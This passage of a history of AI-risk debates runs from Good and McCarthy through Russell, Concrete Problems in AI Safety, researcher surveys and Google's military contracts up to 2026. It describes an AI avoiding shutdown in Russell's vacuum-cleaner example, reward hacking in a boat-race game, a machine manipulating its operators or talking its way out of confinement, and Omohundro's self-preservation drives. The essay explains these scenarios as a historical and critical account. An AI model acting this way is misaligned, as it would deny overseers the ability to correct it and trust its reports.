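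The proviso about docility is circular, because people would need to trust the machine before they could rely on its advice about how to control it. Good saw part of the difficulty. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012), quotes his 1970 explanation of why people could not simply switch the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. Good concluded that people had to watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. Wiener had reached a similar conclusion in 1960 by thinking about speed, but he had not imagined a machine that manages its own supervisors.

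### A hope that turned into a warning

Good mostly presented the machine as something people needed. He opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building it early. In 1962 he had imagined an American machine and a Russian one meeting at a summit and deciding to merge, which he called "a possible route to world government".

In 1998 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers gave Good an award and asked for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat later got a copy from Good's longtime assistant. In it Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he suspected the word "survival" should now be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

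Good had always seen the danger, though Barrat calls this a U-turn. In the 1959 report, which lukeprog also quotes, Good wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His view of the people building the machines did change. He now despaired because of the same rivalry he had once expected two machines to settle at a summit.

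Good's only practical request was for an association to deal with the dangers, which he proposed in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

### What AI researchers replied

Some leading AI researchers shared Good's expectations. Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1970 *Life* quoted him describing a machine of average intelligence that would teach itself to genius level in a few months, which is even closer to Good's argument, but Minsky disowned the quotation.

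The fullest response came from a meeting that histories of AI almost entirely omit. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs it from archives. In June 1972, Donald Michie, who ran machine intelligence research at Edinburgh and had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park, gathered ten men, nearly all of whom worked in AI or computing, at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Michie put Good's 1965 paper on the reading list. The dangers the group listed included loss of control over systems too complex to understand, computers in the hands of "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. They then signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and they called for no action.

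John McCarthy told the group that it was "too early to speculate". In his planned remarks for the meeting, however, he accepted much of Good's argument. He expected a machine as intelligent as a person to become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. He also thought that a system that improved itself in ways nobody understood might be dangerous. If a machine were built to make its designer press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. But McCarthy thought that existing attempts were too primitive to do harm, and that machines would not seek power unless somebody deliberately programmed them to.

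McCarthy repeated his main conclusion in a memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). He wrote that people could keep AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain by producing an uncontrollable AI. He saw "little that can or should be done about this now", because any method of control would have to rest on a better understanding of intelligence. He was right that nobody would gain, but that does not answer Good, since people racing each other might produce such a machine without meaning to.

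Other researchers were divided. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". In the same poll, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

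Michie tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to hold another conference, but could not find enough money or participants. Nobody seems to have founded Good's association. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. One exception was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and that people had little choice but to build them anyway. He argued that a more capable civilisation would be more likely to survive asteroids and viruses.

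AI researchers therefore only partly ignored Good's argument. Several of the best-known people in the field read it or reached similar conclusions, then put the matter off. But McCarthy mostly kept his reasons in his files, and no AI researcher seems to have published a serious refutation before 2000. The field did ignore Good's request for an association.

### Out of the field and back again

Writers outside AI research continued to discuss the idea. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. He also argued that confining such a machine would not work, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find some "helpful advice" that led to its release.

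Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these ideas on the extropians list, a mailing list for futurists, and then in organisations of their own. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, originally to build a safe superintelligence rather than to warn people against one. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His best-known example resembles Wiener's bottle factory but involves a much more capable machine, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because somebody told it to make as many paperclips as possible.

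Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, brought the argument back into technical discussion in 2008. He proposed that almost any goal-seeking system will develop certain "drives" because they help with almost any goal. For example, a machine has a reason to protect itself, because it cannot achieve its goal if it no longer exists. It also has a reason to acquire resources, which would usually help. If Omohundro was right, nobody would have to program a machine to want power, which was the reply that McCarthy's remarks of 1972 had lacked. But his argument assumes that the machine pursues its goal consistently. Burden and colleagues point out that people often don't, and that it is unclear whether intelligent machines would.

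The idea had gained a bad reputation. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complains that critics mocked it as the "rapture of the nerds" and attacked the plots of films instead of the argument. But he also blames its supporters, who disagreed about what the singularity was, when it would come, and whether machines or enhanced humans would bring it about. He writes that it was still unclear by 2009 which arguments the critics were attacking.

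### The panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, renamed since the Austin panel). That year he set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to examine "the myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines.

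AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. Almost all were prominent AI researchers. Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro are not listed. One group studied the near term, another more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third law and ethics (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). The groups then met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. Unlike the AI researchers, the biologists had paused some of their experiments before they met.

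In August 2009, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but it also recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

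The panel dismissed Good's conclusion but accepted a small part of his concern. Its advice to reassure the public was premature if researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood.

The two sides hardly talked to each other. In July 2009 panel members presented their findings at a large AI conference in Pasadena, and that same month researchers from the Singularity Institute spoke at a philosophy conference in Barcelona. A book on the singularity later reprinted the panel's report, with a reply, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012). Even the reply was relaxed, with the remark that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" because more and more people would join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons".

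### Why the field said so little

In 1972 about half of the computer scientists who answered Michie's question thought the risk of a takeover was more than negligible, so disbelief cannot be the whole explanation. Disbelief was more common by 2009, at least among the senior researchers on the panel.

Fear for funding clearly played some part. While Michie was planning the Serbelloni meeting, he learned that Lighthill's report would threaten his grants. He had wanted to discuss threats and the "social responsibility" of researchers, but the final programme was about "social implications" and gave equal room to benefits. Powell concludes that the group was disingenuous in claiming it was too early. That seems harsh on McCarthy, who made the same claim in a memo meant to set out the science "independent of the problem of support". There is weaker evidence that, after the slump of the late 1980s,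 researchers kept quiet for fear of more hype. Muehlhauser found that the field had already learned to avoid grand forecasts by the mid-1970s.

The best explanation for the silence of people who took the argument seriously is that they had nothing to work on. Good had told researchers to give machines the aim of serving human beings, but a programmer in 1972 did not know how to write that aim down and had no machine that could misinterpret it dangerously. The self-improving systems that AI company employees asked governments in 2026 to help pace did not yet exist, even as prototypes.

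In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalls that its members had seen no great urgency. The warnings came from outside AI, and the panel found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman attributed this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work, and did not credit Good, Vinge or Omohundro.

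## Stuart Russell and the making of AI safety into a research topic, from 2014

In 2013 and 2014, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began to speak publicly about the danger of an intelligence explosion. This made it harder to treat the idea as coming from outside the field, as members of the 2009 AAAI panel had been able to do. Russell had written the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig of Google, so many of the people he was warning had learned the subject from it. Its third edition, published the same year as the panel's report, already explained Good's argument and cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

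### A goal with something missing

Russell's argument starts from how AI researchers define success. They give a machine a numerical goal, called a utility or reward function, and try to make the machine score as high as possible. In a 2015 answer on Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers one question a year, he objected that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions".

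In November 2014, Russell argued in mathematical terms that a machine will often disturb things people care about if its goal leaves them out. When a score depends on only some of the variables a machine can affect, the best solution will often push the others to extreme values. A driverless car whose only goal was a quick journey would take every bend as fast as its tyres allowed.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeat an example from the textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. Because it can empty its own container, its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over.

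Suppose the robot scores one point per gram of dirt it collects, the floor holds 100 grams, and the robot can dump and collect all of it ten times an hour. Cleaning the floor once scores 100 points, while an hour of dumping and collecting scores 1,000. After an hour the owner comes home, sees the mess and reaches for the off switch. The robot finishes with 1,000 points if it lets the owner switch it off, but with 8,000 if it locks itself in the spare room and continues for another seven hours. A real vacuum cleaner will not do this, because it has no information about owners or switches. A machine that could work out what the switch does would lock itself in, even without malice or a fear of death.

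The owner could fix the goal by rewarding a clean floor instead of collected dirt, but only if somebody notices the mistake and can still change the machine.

Russell's remedy was to stop giving machines fixed goals. A household robot could watch its owner make coffee and infer that the owner values coffee in the morning, without acquiring the goal of getting coffee for itself. If it remained unsure what people wanted, it would have a reason to ask before doing anything serious. He admitted this would be difficult, since people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. He did not ask for a halt, and thought regulating basic research was infeasible and misdirected.

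### From the last event in history to "robust and beneficial"

Russell's first widely read warning was an article in *The Independent* in spring 2014, written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They said that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They compared researchers to people who receive a message that aliens will arrive in a few decades and reply, "OK, call us when you get here". They cited I. J. Good and imagined machines that could outwit financial markets and invent weapons people could not understand. They did not explain why a machine might do any of this, although Russell had an explanation.

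That summer Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, which argued that such machines could destroy humanity, and the press took up the subject. Tegmark was by then president of the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with large-scale risks. On 2–5 January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies, as well as economists, lawyers and ethicists. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) explains that the organisers excluded journalists and barred people from sharing each other's remarks without permission, so that everyone could speak candidly.

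An open letter followed within days. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, gives its date as 11 January and the number of signatories as just over 70. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence.

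Few AI researchers could object to that. The founders of the AI company DeepMind signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leaders of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. So did Horvitz and Selman, whose panel had doubted any large-scale loss of control. Someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign beside Yudkowsky, so we can infer from the signatures that the signers agreed about research, but little about how dangerous they thought AI was.

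The accompanying research paper put the near future first. Russell and his co-authors began with jobs, law and self-driving cars, and divided the engineering into four parts:

- verification, or whether the designers built the system right
- validity, or whether they built the right system
- security against outsiders who tamper with it
- control, or whether people can still fix a system that they built wrong

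The paper's last topic was machines that surpass people. It compared research on them to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. It also included Russell's point about correction, warning that a system pursuing a task would have reason to avoid being shut down or altered.

Elon Musk gave $10 million after seeing the signatures. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and gave them about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. Each team received less than $200,000 on average. Three projects were about learning people's preferences from their behaviour, as Russell had proposed. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, won a grant to study how a system can act cautiously in situations its designers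 never anticipated.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They wrote about "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

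| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that way is quicker |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its cameras so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone, because it cannot ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

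The first problem shows that a simple wish can be hard to write down. To discourage a robot from changing a room, a designer could subtract points for any difference from how the room started, but the robot would then also try to stop people from moving their own chairs. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, since stopping suddenly may mean dropping it. Amodei and colleagues suggested several other approaches and a way to experiment with each.

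At the end of 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a good example of reward hacking, from an experiment in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It kept catching fire and never finished the race, yet it scored higher than human players. A real program had made the vacuum cleaner's mistake, although it did nothing to stop its designers from correcting it.

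Amodei and colleagues therefore kept Wiener's and Russell's concern about badly stated goals, and the difficulty of supervising a machine closely enough, as engineering problems, but left out extinction and the intelligence explosion. They wrote that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that accidents could be discussed productively without them. They gave a few lines to resistance to being switched off, as an interesting problem that others were studying. In 2017, DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* included a test for it in a set of small simulated worlds. Each world gives the program a visible reward and separately records whether it did what the designers wanted. Two standard learning algorithms earned the reward well but failed to do what the designers wanted, because they were not built to handle a misleading reward.

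Nobody in this sequence asked whether companies should build more capable machines before solving the five problems. Researchers and funders heeded the open letter's request. Russell had also wanted the field to replace its goal of "pure intelligence" with intelligence provably aligned with human values. The field merely absorbed this idea, as companies adopted the vocabulary and hired safety researchers but went on making their systems more capable.

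### Safety research that makes better products

Some people who shared Russell's fears about AI worried that safety research would speed up its development. A method that makes a system do what people want also makes it easier to sell. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a strict rule that any progress is bad if it brings the deadline closer without helping to solve the problem.

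Learning from human feedback is the usual example. In 2017 a team that included Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both co-written *Concrete Problems*, showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. The program then learned to behave as people preferred. This was a step towards scalable oversight, because people had to judge only a small share of what the program did. OpenAI later used the technique to train ChatGPT, whose release set off a commercial race.

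Christiano replied to the critics in 2023. He argued that others would soon have developed something similar, so the effect on the pace of AI was small, and that researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study where it fails. His claim about pace is hard to check, and people could say the same of nearly any invention. His claim about research is better supported, since much later safety work has examined the faults of systems trained this way.

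On Edge, Russell listed "solid economic incentives" among his reasons for optimism, because nobody will buy a household robot that misunderstands its owner. But those incentives mainly encourage companies to fix the safety problems that customers notice, such as a broken vase. Customers may never find out whether a machine would resist being switched off.

### Mars, lizards and the next 25 years

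Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that fearing evil robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas researchers are putting enormous resources into more capable machines. In that reply, the closer comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

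Ng also thought the future was too uncertain for useful work, and he preferred clearly defined problems. That was a reasonable complaint about the 2014 newspaper article, which didn't define any. A year after his remark, Amodei and colleagues had published five clearly defined problems.

Rodney Brooks had co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told readers to relax, because malevolent AI was probably centuries away. He argued that a machine would need both intent and a deep understanding of people to be evil towards them. A Roomba circles a patch of floor until it no longer detects dirt, but it does not know that houses or people exist.

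Russell's argument requires a machine that understands a good deal about people and switches, though not an evil one, as the spare room shows. He and Brooks therefore disagreed here mainly about how long it would take to build one. To his credit, Brooks made specific claims. He wrote that deep learning would not help a machine to know that cats are more like dogs than salamanders, or to explain what it knows. Language models now do both easily, and they are deep-learning systems. He also thought that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. Only 12 have passed, and AI agents already plan and carry out long pieces of work, whether or not that counts as intention. His caution about robots has held up better. Robohub reported in November 2026 that a new study from Horvitz's One Hundred Year project still lists AI with a physical body as an open grand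 challenge.

The third critic, Oren Etzioni, ran the Allen Institute for AI and had signed the open letter. In the 1990s he and Daniel Weld had written that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". In 2016 he criticized Bostrom's book and the press coverage of it. He wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity, and offered a survey as proof.

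Etzioni had asked 193 AAAI fellows, who are distinguished researchers, when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". He used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty of them (41 per cent) replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said it would never happen. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that most experts saw no threat.

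The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had taken part and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as evidence against his own view. They added that nobody ignores climate change just because the worst of it is decades away. They preferred a survey that Bostrom had used, which did cover the risk. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly, but only 29 of the 100 highly cited researchers on the survey's list had answered.

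Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he, Dafoe and Russell all agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought that scientists should judge claims about risk by data and that his survey had provided some, but the survey's data were about dates, not risk. Dafoe and Russell also drew too much from one historical example when they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but plenty of others have been right.

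### Inside one laboratory

David Krueger was already worried about human extinction when he began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013. He recalls telling colleagues over drinks that a superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", and they looked at him as if he were crazy. Most of them had not thought about it. He also remembers people dismissing Russell as a specialist in the old-fashioned AI that came before machine learning, so Russell's textbook had less influence on the researchers whose methods were taking over.

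After the open letter appeared, Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, sent the laboratory's mailing list an article criticising the letter. The article drew 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger. In one he said that the research paper behind the letter conveyed no urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. By 2016, he recalls, the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and tell him about their work on computer vision.

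This is one person's memory of a long argument in which he took a side, although he reproduces his message to the list in full. Some evidence also suggests that money affected what people wanted to hear. Yampolskiy (2021) reports in an earlier survey of the same name, *AI Risk Skepticism*, that senior researchers contacted those who had written a paper on deliberately harmful AI because they feared the paper might hurt the field's funding.

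### What AI researchers said in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Expectations about timing changed much more. In 2022 the respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047.

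The 2023 survey also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median among 1,321 respondents was again 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly reworded version of the question, the median was between 40 and 60 per cent. These people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, so they were not a representative sample.

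The wording of a question also affects the answers. Another group in the 2023 survey estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same catastrophe, and their median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites a more startling case, from a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5 per cent when respondents answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given examples such as being struck by lightning.

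Dietterich, who had signed the 2015 letter and taken one of its grants, refused to answer the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than people at everything. Almost any answer to those could sound alarming. His criticism is fair for the questions about human-level AI, but the question about extinction or disempowerment made no such assumption. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and the 10 per cent result gives that doubt some support. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it was still worth knowing whether most researchers thought the risk was a concern.

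About 15 per cent of those invited took part in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts defends this in its *FAQ* as better than usual, comparing it with another survey of AI researchers that was 53 per cent larger but had a 4 per cent response rate. In July 2025, replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote that results from a 2024 round should be out soon.

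*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about safety research were the least worried. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about "drives". Knowing little about the research may explain the lack of worry, but people who are not worried also have less reason to read about it.

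In May and June 2026, the median forecast from a panel of experts was a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause a single event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A bad industrial accident could meet that threshold, so the figure does not show that researchers have become more worried about extinction since 2023.

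## Two warnings inside Google: military work and large language models, 2018 to 2026

Employees who criticise their own company may lose their jobs, and two groups at Google took that risk. In 2018, several thousand employees asked Google to give up a military contract, and it did. In 2020, a small research team questioned the race to build larger language models, and by the end of February 2021 both of the team's leaders were no longer at Google.

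### The drone contract

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. The Defense Department aimed to turn its data into "actionable intelligence and insights", according to Global News. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis more bluntly, as part of targeting. The website Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement in March 2018, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018).

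In April, employees sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war" (IT-Online, *Google workers protest Pentagon deal*, 2018). They asked Google to cancel its work on Maven, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Computer scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1980s had mostly argued that the software would fail. The Google employees thought their software might make drone strikes more accurate, so better engineering could not have resolved their objection.

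*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed and a dozen resigned, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) puts the resignations in the dozens. The signers included dozens of senior engineers. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting, and in May researchers outside Google published a letter supporting the employees. Google then decided to let the contract expire rather than cancel it, which gave the employees most of what they had asked for.

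### The weapons pledge

On 7 June 2018, Google answered the request for a policy by publishing a set of AI principles. It promised not to build weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

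The pledge was narrower than a promise never to build warfare technology. Google could have argued that its new principles allowed Maven, because a program that picks out vehicles in drone video is not itself a weapon and the Pentagon said Maven's purpose was intelligence. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in 2026, writes that the pledge still led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018 (Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*).

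In 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, TIME reported. They objected that Google's cloud business was selling AI developed at DeepMind to armed forces engaged in war, which they considered a breach of Google's AI principles.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. According to Turner, Hassabis argued that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would win out, and insisted that the principles had not changed because Google still weighed benefits against harms. The second claim is hard to accept, because the 2018 principles also called for weighing benefits against harms but ruled out weapons whatever the result.

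### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Legal experts told Nolan that lawful uses can include what amounts to mass surveillance, because American agencies may buy commercial data about people from brokers and have AI assemble it into detailed profiles.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already worked with the Pentagon but prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It refused the new wording on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe what followed. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by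 two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, and in November Morse thought that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Google agreed to similar wording on 27 April. A day earlier, more than 580 employees had urged Pichai to reject all classified work, The Next Web reported. They called this the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with harmful uses. The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, also read the contract as requiring Google to remove safeguards that prevent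 the government from doing something lawful.

Google can still turn down a project that is obviously a weapon, as it did in February when it withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. But under a general contract for classified work, it may never learn that the Pentagon is using its AI in a weapon.

The protests continued after the signing. DeepMind employees in Britain began trying to form a union in May, and a Google director resigned over the military contracts in June. Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids and left in October. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026),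 a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews, includes Google's reply that it reviews all such contracts through a consistent process and forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns.

### A paper about size

The other warning was about large language models, which Google had helped to create. In 2020, the term "language model" meant a program that learns to predict words from the text around them. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Google's Switch-C, from 2021, had about 1.6 trillion. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models could be too big. Emily Bender was a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

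They began with energy and cost, citing an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for a good design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person takes nearly 57 years to emit that much, at about 5 tonnes a year. Such a search could cost $150,000 in computing to raise a standard quality score for English-to-German translation by 0.1. They argued that poor communities would suffer most from the climate damage, while people who spoke English and could afford the devices would get most of the benefit.

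Their second complaint was that nobody knew what was in the training data. Even a huge collection of web pages can be unrepresentative of humanity. OpenAI had chosen the pages for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, and 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering could make the imbalance worse. For one dataset, developers threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. This removed pornography but would also remove pages on which gay people used some of those words about themselves. Bender and colleagues proposed that researchers collect only as much data as they could document.

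They also thought the field was misdirecting its effort. Researchers were competing for the top scores on tests of language understanding, but careful changes to some of those tests had shown that the models relied on accidental clues in the questions. Bender and colleagues concluded that "no actual language understanding is taking place", and that these contests took time away from other approaches.

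Finally, they warned that people would assume fluent text came from someone who meant it. They described a language model as a system for stitching together bits of language "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability). They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The police might have doubted the translation if it had been less fluent.

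### Two accounts of a departure

Gebru left Google in early December 2020, before the paper was published. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from her and one from Jeff Dean, head of Google's research division.

Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although the company required two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". The scientific reasons he gave were that the paper discussed the environmental cost of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. According to Dean, Gebru then threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone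 consulted in the review, and the company accepted her resignation.

Gebru wrote that she had told the public-relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In late November her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper within about a week. At first nobody would tell her what was wrong with it. Later she learned that her manager could read the criticisms to her from a confidential document, but she could not know who had written them. By her account, reported in Data Center Dynamics, she then sent an email saying that she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and that if there was none she would resign after an appropriate time. Google cut off her access at once, and she said it had fired her.

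In both accounts, she set conditions and raised the possibility of leaving. The accounts differ on whether that was a resignation, and Google's decision to end her employment immediately makes it look more like a dismissal. Dean's scientific objections would have been reasonable comments from a referee, but they would normally lead to a few more references, not an order to withdraw a paper.

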